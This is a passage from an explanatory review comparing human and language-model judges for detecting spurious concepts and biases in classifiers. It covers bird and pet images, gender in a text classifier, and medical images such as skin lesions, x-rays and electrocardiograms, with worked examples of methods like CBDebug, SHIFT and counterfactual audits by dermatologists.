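The language model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, and it judged only the concepts expressed in words. Its instructions included Enouen and Galhotra's definition of a spurious concept, which excludes the object's physical attributes, and listed background scenery and co-occurring objects as examples of spurious concepts. On average, the model marked more concepts as spurious than the students did.

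Both sets of instructions pointed to backgrounds, and the known bias in both datasets is a background, so neither judge had to work out what kind of bias to look for. The language model's definition of "spurious" would also exclude any bias in the appearance of the object itself. For example, it would not cover "dark fur" in the classifier that Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues trained on dark cats and beige dogs, because dark fur is a physical attribute of the animal.

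### How far the students agreed

The two students who judged the same model agreed on PIP-Net's patches an average of 97.9% of the time for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift. Average agreement on the concepts expressed in words was only 51.4% for Waterbirds and 44.8% for MetaShift.

Enouen and Galhotra give no formula for agreement, so the low figures could measure either how often two students gave the same verdict or how much the sets of concepts they marked overlap. Suppose two students judge 20 concepts and each marks 8, with 5 in common. They gave the same verdict on 14 of the 20 (5 marked by both and 9 by neither), which is 70%. But they share only 5 of the 11 concepts that at least one of them marked, which is 45%. The students agreed about as often as two people tossing coins if the reported figures measure shared verdicts, but moderately if they measure overlap.

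The high figures for patches are also hard to compare with the others. If two students each marked 10 of 150 patches and had none in common, they would agree on the other 130, or 87%. Patches may still be easier to judge, because a patch of bamboo is plainly not part of a bird, whereas a word such as "matted" could describe feathers or undergrowth.

### From marked concepts to training weights

Enouen and Galhotra call their repair method CBDebug. It converts a judge's list of spurious concepts into information about individual training pictures, in four steps:

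1. Label. Run every training picture through the model and record its scores for the marked concepts. If the judge marked "lake" and "forest", each picture now has a rough label for its background.
2. Reweight. Make a copy of the data in which the class labels are shuffled, so that they no longer have any connection with the concept scores. Train a second classifier to tell real pairings of scores and label from shuffled ones. If it gives a pairing the probability p of being shuffled, the picture's weight is u = p / (1 − p).
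3. Augment. Alter some of the pictures with low weights by adding a marked concept to them, and keep their class labels.
4. Retrain the model on the altered pictures, counting each one according to its weight.

For example, suppose the marked concepts reveal the background perfectly. Of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds, 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have land backgrounds. Shuffling the labels would pair "waterbird" with land about 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 times, but the real data contain only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. For this pairing, the second classifier should therefore output p = 825 / (825 + 56) = 0.936, which gives each of the 56 pictures a weight of 825 / 56 = 14.7 in the retraining.

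The table compares these ideal weights with the average weights that the method produced from one student's choices.

| Group | Training pictures | Ideal weight | Actual average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the ideal weights, land backgrounds would make up 74% of the total weight for both landbirds and waterbirds, so the background would not help predict the type of bird. With the actual weights, they make up about 88% of the weight for landbirds and 39% for waterbirds, compared with 95% and 5% in the original data. The link between bird and background is much weaker but remains, probably because the concept scores measure the background only roughly.

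Augmentation is meant to weaken it further. To get the probability of altering each picture, the program subtracts the picture's weight from the largest weight, rescales the results to between 0 and 1, and squares them. If the weights run from 0 to 10, a picture with a weight of 0.6 has a probability of 0.94² = 0.88, and one with a weight of 7.1 has a probability of 0.08. For the post-hoc model, the program blends the picture with an image of a marked concept, such as bamboo, at a quarter of full strength. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that show the marked concepts.

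### Separating the judge from the retraining

The next table shows the results for the post-hoc model, the only one that both people and language models assessed. "Ordinary retraining" means removing the marked concepts and training again on the unchanged data.

| Treatment and judge | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
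| Original model | 63.5% | 25.8% | 92.9% | 84.5% |
| Removal only, students | 61.2% | 13.9% | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| Removal only, GPT-3.5 | 64.6% | 2.5% | 90.5% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary retraining, students | 66.9% | 33.2% | 93.1% | 84.4% |
| Ordinary retraining, GPT-3.5 | 69.0% | 38.0% | 92.4% | 83.0% |
| Reweighting only, students | 80.0% | 55.6% | 93.1% | 87.3% |
| Reweighting only, GPT-3.5 | 80.1% | 61.9% | 92.0% | 84.1% |
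| Full CBDebug, students | 73.6% | 51.9% | 93.4% | 89.3% |
| Full CBDebug, GPT-3.5 | 76.0% | 58.3% | 93.0% | 87.5% |

The comparison is nearly direct because the students and the language model assessed the same trained models, and the same repair followed. However, their instructions differed, and the students' figures are averages over six sessions, while the language model's are averages over three.

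With full CBDebug, the language model's choices gave a worst-group accuracy 6.4 points higher than the students' on Waterbirds and 1.8 points lower on MetaShift. The students' Waterbirds results varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so the experiment does not show that either judge is better. It suggests that an inexpensive language model can stand in for graduate students when the concepts are listed in words and the bias comes from the image background.

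The kind of retraining made a much larger difference. On Waterbirds, removing the concepts the students chose lowered worst-group accuracy by 11.9 points. Ordinary retraining then raised it to 7.4 points above the original, and full CBDebug raised it to 26.1 points above, so the method of retraining accounts for 18.7 of the 26.1 points. Reweighting alone did better than full CBDebug on Waterbirds with either judge's choices, so the augmentation seems to have hurt accuracy there, although it helped on MetaShift.

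Even after the 26-point gain, accuracy on the worst group was only 51.9%, and random guessing between two classes would get 50% in every group. PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy started much higher than the post-hoc model's on Waterbirds but much lower on MetaShift. With the students' feedback, it rose from 71.9% to 79.4% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 57.3% on MetaShift.

Ordinary retraining had so little effect because the post-hoc model switched to other backgrounds. In one example, it replaced the removed concepts with "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. After CBDebug, the leading concepts were nearly all parts of birds, such as "duck-like body" and "orange wings".

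These results do not show how much the judgement contributed, because Enouen and Galhotra did not run CBDebug with randomly marked concepts. The nearest comparison is with Learning from Failure, a method that needs no judge and reweights pictures using assumptions about how networks learn biases. With PIP-Net, its worst-group accuracy was 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. CBDebug with the students' feedback scored 4.0 and 1.3 points higher, but these differences are within the variation between sessions.

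Retraining may also hide differences between judges. If one student marks "lake" and another marks "sea", they disagree, but both words score high on the same pictures and lead to similar weights. This could explain why retraining often worked despite the students' low agreement on words.

Only the language model judged the concepts for CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from dark hair. Worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The concept "male face" disappeared from the main evidence for dark hair, but the new list included "granite", "mirror" and "house", which are no better reasons for calling someone's hair dark. Someone would have to judge the concepts again after retraining, perhaps more than once.

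### Removing gender from a text classifier

The same approach works on text. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so, as with the keyboards and cats, no example broke the link between gender and profession.

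The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues split these activations into features with sparse autoencoders, then estimated how much each feature mattered:

effect of a feature = loss with the feature set to zero − loss as it is

Setting each of thousands of features to zero and measuring the change in loss would take too long, so the researchers estimated the change with gradients. In the simplest version, the estimate is the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature, multiplied by the change in the feature. If a feature has an activation of 3 and the gradient is −0.2, setting it to zero raises the loss by about (−3) × (−0.2) = 0.6. The classifier would do noticeably worse without this feature, so the feature goes on the list.

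For each of the 67 features on the list, the researchers read passages of web text where it was most active and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote words associated with women, and set these 55 to zero. They call this procedure SHIFT. The table shows results on balanced data, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, where 50% means no reliance on gender.

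| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed by an oracle | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed by an oracle | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data (oracle) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two oracles used the balanced data to find the features or neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. The researchers, who did not use labels from that data, matched the better oracle on overall accuracy and beat it by 13 points in the worst group. They could not do the same with individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of them, so a judge's success also depends on how intelligible the units are.

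Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT can remove unintended signals that nobody knew about in advance. Their experiment does not really test this, because the judges were the researchers who had built the gender bias into the data. It shows that informed people can sort features well, so it is closer to the pruning study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues than to a search for an unknown bias.

Ordinary retraining worked much better here than in the bird classifier, although the training data were still completely biased. This is probably because the removal had already taken out nearly all the information about gender, leaving little to relearn. Retraining could still make the bird classifier rely on dozens of background concepts that nobody had marked because the classifier had not been using them.

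Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test with larger language models. These are the worst-group accuracies for SHIFT:

| Language model | Original | After removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 24.4% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.1% | 43.7% | 92.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.4% | 67.9% | 90.3% |

Removal provided 80% of the total gain for Pythia-70M, 45% for Gemma-2-2B and 67% for Gemma-2-9B. Final accuracy alone would therefore be a misleading measure of how well the judges had chosen, especially for Gemma-2-2B.

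Yin and colleagues also propose a faster way to list the features, CircuitLasso, which fits a regression with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. For Gemma-2-9B, it took 107 seconds instead of 908 and gave similar accuracy. These times don't include interpreting the features, which the researchers still did by hand for both methods, reading through 59 or 71 features.

### Automating the judgement in SHIFT

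Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it five passages that activated a feature and the five words that the feature promoted most. It then scored from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each concept on a list, such as "gender", "professor" and "nurse". The program treated any score of 1 or more as related, and removed influential features rated unrelated to the profession.

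To check the scores, the researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and a model each label 30% of features as gender-related. They would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of features by chance, so an observed agreement of 80% gives κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. Karvonen and colleagues found moderate agreement, with κ = 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. They had adjusted the instructions after looking at examples of disagreement, so agreement on new features could be lower.

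The language model often gave a score of 0 to features that were related to a concept. In this procedure, such a mistake can remove valid evidence. For example, if the model failed to connect a feature for hospital work with nursing, that feature would count as unrelated to the profession. Marks and colleagues had asked the more open question of whether a feature was relevant to the task, and had looked at the features themselves instead of choosing from a list of concepts.

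The automated version also has a different purpose. It uses a classifier's improvement to compare autoencoders:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

The classifier that Marks and colleagues repaired by hand would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. An autoencoder scores well if it represents gender and profession with separate features, so that removing one leaves the other intact.

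The language model judge was largely unnecessary for this purpose. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81. *SAEBench* (2025), a later set of tests for autoencoders, left the language model out to avoid its cost and possible biases. The benchmark instead trains a second classifier to predict the spurious attribute, such as gender, and removes the features that matter most to that classifier.

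But this requires labels for the spurious attribute, so somebody has already identified the bias. The test no longer includes the decision that SHIFT left to a person. With Gemma-2-2B, the classifier mostly used profession, so Karvonen and colleagues reversed the roles, removing profession and measuring the improvement in predicting gender. That is a sensible way to test an autoencoder, but it shows that the score does not depend on which attribute is spurious. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the score also changes with technical settings of the classifiers, such as batch size.

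A newer language model did not agree with people much better in a related task. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-235B-Thinking and three psychologists judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138, and both accepted 103. The model found 75% of the features that the psychologists accepted, but they accepted only 36% of the features it chose. These counts give a kappa of about 0.31. As in CBDebug, the language model marked more than people did, although the task here was not to find spurious features. In the end, the researchers had one psychologist check the model's labels and sent doubtful cases to all three.

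### Multimodal models that search for a bias

Multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, can do more of the search than judge a list. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built a program called SAIA around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It proposes an attribute that a classifier might rely on, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises the proposal if the classifier's scores do not fit. In one case, its first result was that a classifier recognised teddy bears by "educational settings", but further tests pointed to a child interacting with the bear.

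Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers with known biases. Each combined an object detector with a second program that lowered the score unless a certain attribute was present, such as a beach behind a bird. SAIA's descriptions predicted the classifiers' behaviour better than earlier programs' descriptions did. GPT-4 also compared the descriptions with the true bias and chose SAIA's about 60% of the time when the bias was strong.

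SAIA did less well when the bias went against expectations, as with a detector that responded more to aprons worn by men than by women. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's assumptions limit the ideas it generates. Participants who used ESCAPE had similar difficulty with the link between jeans and dogs.

Ten other classifiers had two biases each. SAIA identified both in four of the five classifiers that required both attributes, but in only one of the five where either attribute was enough. Li and colleagues think SAIA tends to stop once it has found one. People also often missed biases when there were several, but nobody has tested people and SAIA on the same classifiers. The user also has to decide whether an attribute SAIA finds is spurious.

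A 2026 program covers models that rank pictures by how well they match a text. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, use one model to caption every picture in a collection and a language model to list what the captions mention. For each item, they compare how common it is among the top results with how common it is in the whole collection:

Δ = share among the top results − share in the collection

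When the researchers searched photographs of faces for "person" with a model called AIMv2, Asian women were 18.7 percentage points more common among the top results than in the collection. To check whether such patterns came from the models rather than this collection, they repeated the search on a second set of faces. Of 15 associations, 14 had the same direction in both sets.

The captioning model makes mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not reverse the result. If it mentions an item in a share α of the pictures that contain it and a share β of those that do not, the expected difference is

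observed Δ = (α − β) × true Δ

Suppose a captioning model mentions a smile for 60% of smiling faces and 10% of others. If 40% of the people in the collection and 60% of those in the top results are smiling, the captions will mention smiles in 30% and 40% of the pictures, respectively. The observed difference is 10 percentage points instead of 20, but it is in the right direction.

This assumes that the error rates are the same in both sets. If the captioning model detects smiles more easily in clear portraits, and clear portraits also rank higher, the captions could show a difference where there is none. The program also flags any association, whether or not it is improper. Parent and colleagues did not compare it with human judges.

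### Multimodal models that judge explanations

The most direct recent comparison between people and multimodal models is about the quality of explanations. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) showed participants, mostly students, a picture with the explanations of two concept bottleneck models. Each explanation listed up to five concepts with their weights. Participants chose the more useful explanation or called it a tie. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons, for a total of 2,700 judgements.

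Five openly available multimodal models then rated each explanation from 1 to 9, and the researchers added up their ratings. Where people had a clear preference, the combined rating matched it 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Where all three people had agreed, it matched 83.3%. The best single model reached 63.3%, so combining several judges helped.

The three people judging each comparison agreed unanimously in only 31.4% of cases, and all gave different answers in 12.1%. Some of the models' apparent errors therefore reflect disagreement among people. When the models chose directly between two explanations, swapping the order of the explanations changed the answer in 17% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the model, so Karadag and colleagues had them rate each explanation separately.

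An explanation can get a good rating even if the classifier is biased. The models were instructed to favour concepts that are relevant to the predicted class and have plausible weights. Suppose two classifiers both recognise waterbirds by the water. The first classifier's explanation lists "lake", while the second's lists "webbed feet" because its score for that concept actually depends on the water. The second explanation would get the better rating, although the first is more useful to someone looking for a bias.

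A similar problem affects programs that judge heatmaps. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a multimodal model to score, from 0 to 5, how well a classifier's attention covers the object and avoids the background. This could catch a classifier that relies on water in the background, but one that tells cats from dogs by fur colour could still score 5, because fur is part of the object.

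Model judges may also share the biases they are supposed to find. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested how much 194 vision-language models rely on spurious cues. Using larger models stopped helping when the biases were more complex. A multimodal judge that associates waterbirds with lakes could easily accept "lake" as good evidence, so a comparison with human judges should include biases that the model is likely to share.

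## Medical images, where judging a concept takes expertise

The judges so far, whether people or language models, could mostly rely on common knowledge about birds, pets and furniture, but medical images are harder to judge. Dermatologists regard a bluish-white veil over a mole as a specific sign of melanoma. Someone without their training might mistake it for a lighting artefact and remove it from a classifier, which would discard real evidence.

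No study described here gives specialists and software the same task of finding a bias, so there is no direct evidence on which does it better. In each study, software does some steps and people do others. For example, the doctors in Furby and colleagues' study corrected concept scores but did not have to decide whether those concepts should count at all.

### Coloured patches as a sign of safety

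The archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) includes SONIC, a collection of benign lesions photographed with coloured calibration patches. A classifier trained on the archive can learn that a patch means the lesion is benign. It may then miss a melanoma with a patch beside it.

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, tested whether a program could name these patches without being told about them. They start with the multimodal model Qwen3-VL-8B and train it to write more distinctive descriptions:

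1. The model writes 16 descriptions of each picture.
2. CLIP measures how well each description matches its own picture and the other pictures in the batch.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write descriptions that fit their own picture better than the others.
4. The process repeats for ten rounds.

The score of a description c for its picture x is

R(c, x) = log [exp(t · vₓ / 0.07) / Σ exp(t · v / 0.07)]

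Here t is CLIP's vector for the description, vₓ is its vector for the picture, and the sum runs over all pictures in the batch. Suppose the batch has three pictures. "Mole on pale skin" has a similarity of 0.25 to all three, so its own picture accounts for a third of the total and the score is log(1/3) = −1.10. "Orange circular marker" has a similarity of 0.30 to its own picture and 0.20 to the other two, so its own picture accounts for 68% of the total and the score rises to −0.39.

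The researchers trained the model on 1,300 unlabelled nature photographs and no skin images. When they applied it to 29,967 ISIC pictures, its concepts included "orange circular marker", "green circular patch" and "round sticker-like texture". Naming a sticker takes no medical knowledge, so this test is easier than naming a subtle change in the skin.

Xiang and colleagues used labels to decide which concepts to act on. They ranked groups of similar concepts by how well each group separated SONIC pictures from the rest, and kept the top ten. They set a cut-off so that the share of pictures flagged matched the share of descriptions that mentioned a patch. Both choices required them to know that patches were the problem. Without that knowledge, a user would have to notice the patches among all the other concepts, and the researchers did not test whether a dermatologist or anyone else would.

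Their only human study, which had a different purpose, asked ten volunteers to compare descriptions of 39 pictures of other subjects, such as galaxies and blood cells. The volunteers preferred the trained model's descriptions 96% of the time. Their instructions said that any information about the background was low quality. A volunteer who applied this rule to skin lesions would mark down a description for mentioning a patch.

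### What filtering out the patches achieved

The program flagged 6,463 training pictures, of which 95.5% belonged to the SONIC collection (the precision). Those SONIC pictures made up 83.4% of the whole collection (the recall). These figures imply that the collection had about 7,400 pictures, and that the program missed about 1,230 of them and wrongly flagged about 290 other pictures.

Xiang and colleagues removed the flagged pictures and retrained the last stage of the classifier. To test it, they inserted a patch into pictures of malignant lesions that it had classified correctly. The patch made the classifier misclassify 74.9% of these lesions before the retraining and 59.9% after it, so the retraining reduced the classifier's dependence on patches but did not remove it.

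One likely reason is that every SONIC lesion is benign. Removing five sixths of these pictures makes patches rarer in the training data, but the remaining patches still appear only with benign lesions. Adding pictures of malignant lesions with patches to the training data would break that link, but the researchers inserted patches only in the test pictures.

Part of the improvement may also have come from malignant lesions making up a larger share of the remaining data, since nearly all the removed pictures were benign. That alone could make a classifier predict "malignant" more often, with or without a patch. Removing the same number of random benign pictures would have shown how large this effect was, but the researchers do not report such a comparison.

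### Showing outliers to developers and specialists

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, look for biases by finding unusual behaviour in a classifier. They first divide each prediction among the network's units according to how much each unit contributed. These contributions are called relevances. The classifier handles pictures with similar relevances in a similar way.

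For example, suppose a network has three units, which respond to colour, border and rulers. Two moles have relevances of (4, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 0), and a third has (0, 1, 5). The cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of relevances, is 0.04 between the first two moles and 0.88 between the first and the third. The third mole is an outlier because the classifier relied mainly on the ruler.

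A program turns these distances into a two-dimensional map in which similar pictures lie close together. It can also map the units, placing them close together if the classifier uses them in similar ways. Developers and medical specialists then look at the points far from the rest and decide whether they represent a bias. Pahde and colleagues stress that this takes expertise, since an outlier may also reflect valid clinical reasoning that the classifier rarely uses.

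The researchers applied the approach to three medical image datasets and one dataset of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The datasets contained known artefacts, and the researchers added others.

| Data | Artefacts already present | Artefact added |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Plasters near benign moles, rulers and pen marks near malignant lesions | Black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, in 20% of melanomas |
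| Views inside the gut | Insertion tubes, mainly in pictures without disease | Timestamp, in 10% of pictures with disease |
| Chest x-rays | Pacemakers, mainly with enlarged hearts | Extra brightness, in 10% of enlarged hearts |
| Electrocardiograms | – | Static noise, in 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle |

Common sense is not enough to judge a concept like the pacemaker. A pacemaker doesn't show whether the heart is enlarged, but a layperson might well accept it as evidence because it is a real sign that the patient has had heart trouble. A classifier that relies on pacemakers could miss patients who have not been treated yet.

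Pahde and colleagues report detecting all the artefacts they considered, but no single map showed every one. For melanoma, a map based on heatmaps showed the black circle, which is always in the same place. The rulers, which can lie anywhere, formed a group only when the map used relevances from inside the network. The maps of units showed rulers, white hair and a bluish tint.

Common artefacts were sometimes harder to find as outliers than rare ones, so checking only the outliers could miss the most widespread bias. Half of the recordings with a thickened ventricle contained the static noise, so it was normal for the classifier to rely on it, and the affected recordings did not stand out. The researchers found the noise by also examining the classifier's typical strategies for that class.

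The researchers knew about these artefacts in advance, and they do not report a test in which specialists judged the maps. Such a test would need to measure whether specialists can tell an artefact from a sign of disease. The bluish tint, for example, could come from a camera setting or be the veil that points to melanoma, and a dermatologist would have to look at the pictures to tell which.

### Finding more affected pictures and correcting the classifier

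Once someone has identified a few pictures with an artefact, a program can fit a concept vector to them and use it to score and rank the remaining pictures. A person then checks the highest-scoring pictures, corrects the labels and refits the vector. When Pahde and colleagues did this for rulers and pacemakers, the highest-scoring pictures among those labelled as free of the artefact did contain it, and the earlier annotators had missed it. The software improved on people's work here, but its task was to find more examples of a known artefact, not to decide whether something is an artefact.

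The vector can also be used to correct the classifier without retraining it. If h is the artefact's vector and a is a picture's list of activations, the corrected activations are

a′ = a − λh

The number λ sets how much to remove, for example enough to bring the picture down to the average for pictures without the artefact. The program can apply this correction to every picture or only to those where it detects the artefact. The table shows accuracy for one type of network and the artefacts the researchers added.

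| Data and artefact | Clean pictures, correction always on | Clean pictures, correction only when needed | Pictures with the artefact, correction only when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, black circle | 82% | 87% | 60% |
| Gut, timestamp | 83% | 97% | 92% |
| Chest x-rays, brightness | 72% | 81% | 76% |

Before correction, the skin classifier classified 87% of clean pictures correctly but only 28% of pictures with the black circle. It called 2% of non-melanoma lesions melanoma when there was no circle and 85% when there was one. The selective correction therefore recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on clean pictures.

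Correcting every picture lowered the classifier's score on clean gut pictures by 14 points compared with the selective version. Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage, which happens when the artefact's vector overlaps with valid concepts. Even when a specialist correctly identifies an artefact, removing it may therefore make the classifier worse, as happened when people pruned concepts from everyday pictures.

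### Two dermatologists and five classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues gave specialists a larger role. They examined five skin cancer classifiers, including two from smartphone apps, and planted no bias in any. The specialists were two board-certified dermatologists on the research team, each with six years of experience.

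The dermatologists worked from counterfactuals, the kind of altered picture that Sixt and colleagues used for Peeky and Stretchy. For each photograph of a lesion, a generative model made one version that the classifier called benign and another that it called malignant. The procedure then had four steps:

1. The dermatologists rejected pictures with visible flaws, which left 192 photographs for each classifier.
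2. They looked at each pair of versions without knowing which was which or which classifier it came from, and said which looked more like melanoma.
3. They described every difference they noticed. For the first 100 pairs, they typed their answers freely.
4. The researchers grouped these answers into a list, from which the dermatologists could choose for the remaining pairs. They could still type new ones.

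This works only if the generative model changes only what the classifier uses. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by training the generative model on pictures in which every melanoma had a red dot in the corner, while the classifier had never trained on such dots. An existing method for making counterfactuals changed the dot, which would have led a viewer to report a bias the classifier did not have. Their improved version did not change the dot.

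Twenty pairs take about half an hour, so the 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours, far longer than people need to prune a short list of concepts.

### What the dermatologists found

All five classifiers relied most on how dark the lesion was, and nearly always treated darker lesions as more dangerous, as dermatologists do. Some also used the blue-white veil or irregular pigment networks. But the dermatologists also noticed differences in the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots, texture and overall pinkness. For one classifier, the two versions of the image differed in pinkness in 42% of the pairs made from dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

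To check the effect of the pink tint independently of the dermatologists, the researchers shifted only the colours of 20,260 pictures and recorded each classifier's output. As the dermatologists had reported, a pinker picture made one classifier lean towards "benign" and another towards "malignant". A patient's result could therefore depend on the lighting or the camera.

This is a good result, given that viewers in the earlier studies often missed colour biases. Seeing two versions of the same lesion side by side may have helped the dermatologists as much as their training did. The study cannot separate the two explanations because no laypeople looked at the same pairs.

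The two dermatologists in DeGrave's *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024) usually agreed on whether an attribute had an effect and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. One might note an attribute in many pairs and the other in far fewer. Their shared conclusions are therefore more reliable than any ranking of attributes by frequency. Two people are also too few to show how much dermatologists in general would differ.

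The software did not name any attributes, so the dermatologists supplied every name. DeGrave lists 45 attributes for the dermoscopic pictures alone. But the dermatologists could describe only what the generative model had changed, and DeGrave suspects that the model rarely makes large changes in shape, such as making a lesion bigger. They also could not name a pattern that people cannot see or have no word for.

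DeGrave and colleagues say their analysis also provides little information about features that seldom appear in the pictures they examined, such as patches. Their audit could therefore have missed the coloured patches that Xiang and colleagues' program named, while a list of captions might never have mentioned a slight pink tint. Nobody has used both methods on the same classifier, which would show how much their findings overlap.

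Nobody knows every bias in the five classifiers, so recall and precision can't be calculated for the dermatologists' answers and compared with the figures from ESCAPE. The dermatologists' answers can be compared with the classifiers' outputs only on which version of a lesion looked more like melanoma. They mostly agreed, but this is little evidence about bias, because the classifier that agreed best with the dermatologists was one of those that reacted to the pink tint, and it was not the most accurate.

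### When experts are unsure what counts as spurious

The dermatologists could not classify every attribute as valid or spurious. For example, DeGrave and colleagues noted in 2023 that brown spots on the surrounding skin may indicate age or sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but that no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them. In 2024, DeGrave cited evidence that sun damage is more common around melanomas than around harmless moles.

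Researchers had suspected that classifiers used sun damage to recognise other skin conditions, and a later study found that sun damage also helped people diagnose one of these conditions. A rule that everything outside the lesion is spurious, like the instructions about backgrounds in several earlier experiments, would have excluded this clue.

Darker surrounding skin made the classifiers more likely to predict "malignant", but the altered pictures did not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to poor lighting. DeGrave changed the brightness by several methods, and the results depended on the method. Either explanation would be concerning, but they call for different remedies.

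Medical training may not be enough to recognise a spurious attribute. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a later audit at Google of eight prediction tasks that used photographs of the eye, pictures of the retina and chest x-rays. A generative model changed one attribute of an image at a time, and a program kept the attributes that most affected the classifier. A panel that included clinicians and social scientists then interpreted those attributes.

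In this audit, software proposed and ranked the attributes, and people named and judged them. For example, thicker eyeliner in a photograph led one classifier to predict less haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Women wear eyeliner more often than men and tend to have less haemoglobin, so the classifier was probably using eyeliner as a sign of the patient's sex. Recognising this takes knowledge of who wears make-up as well as of how haemoglobin differs by sex.

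Another classifier predicted patients' race from chest x-rays, partly from the apparent position of the collarbone. That position also depends on whether the patient stands or lies in a hospital bed. Prompted by the panel's interpretation, the researchers checked the dataset and found that the proportions of x-rays taken standing and lying down differed by race in the direction that would explain the pattern.

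Lang and Cole-Lewis's account doesn't include the size of the panel or how much its members agreed. Besides calling an attribute valid or spurious, the panel could classify it as a known association that needs more statistical work or a new one that needs investigation. Pale eyelid margins, for example, led a classifier to predict high blood sugar. Earlier research had linked diabetes to disease of the glands in the eyelids, so the paleness could be a real sign of diabetes that doctors do not yet use.
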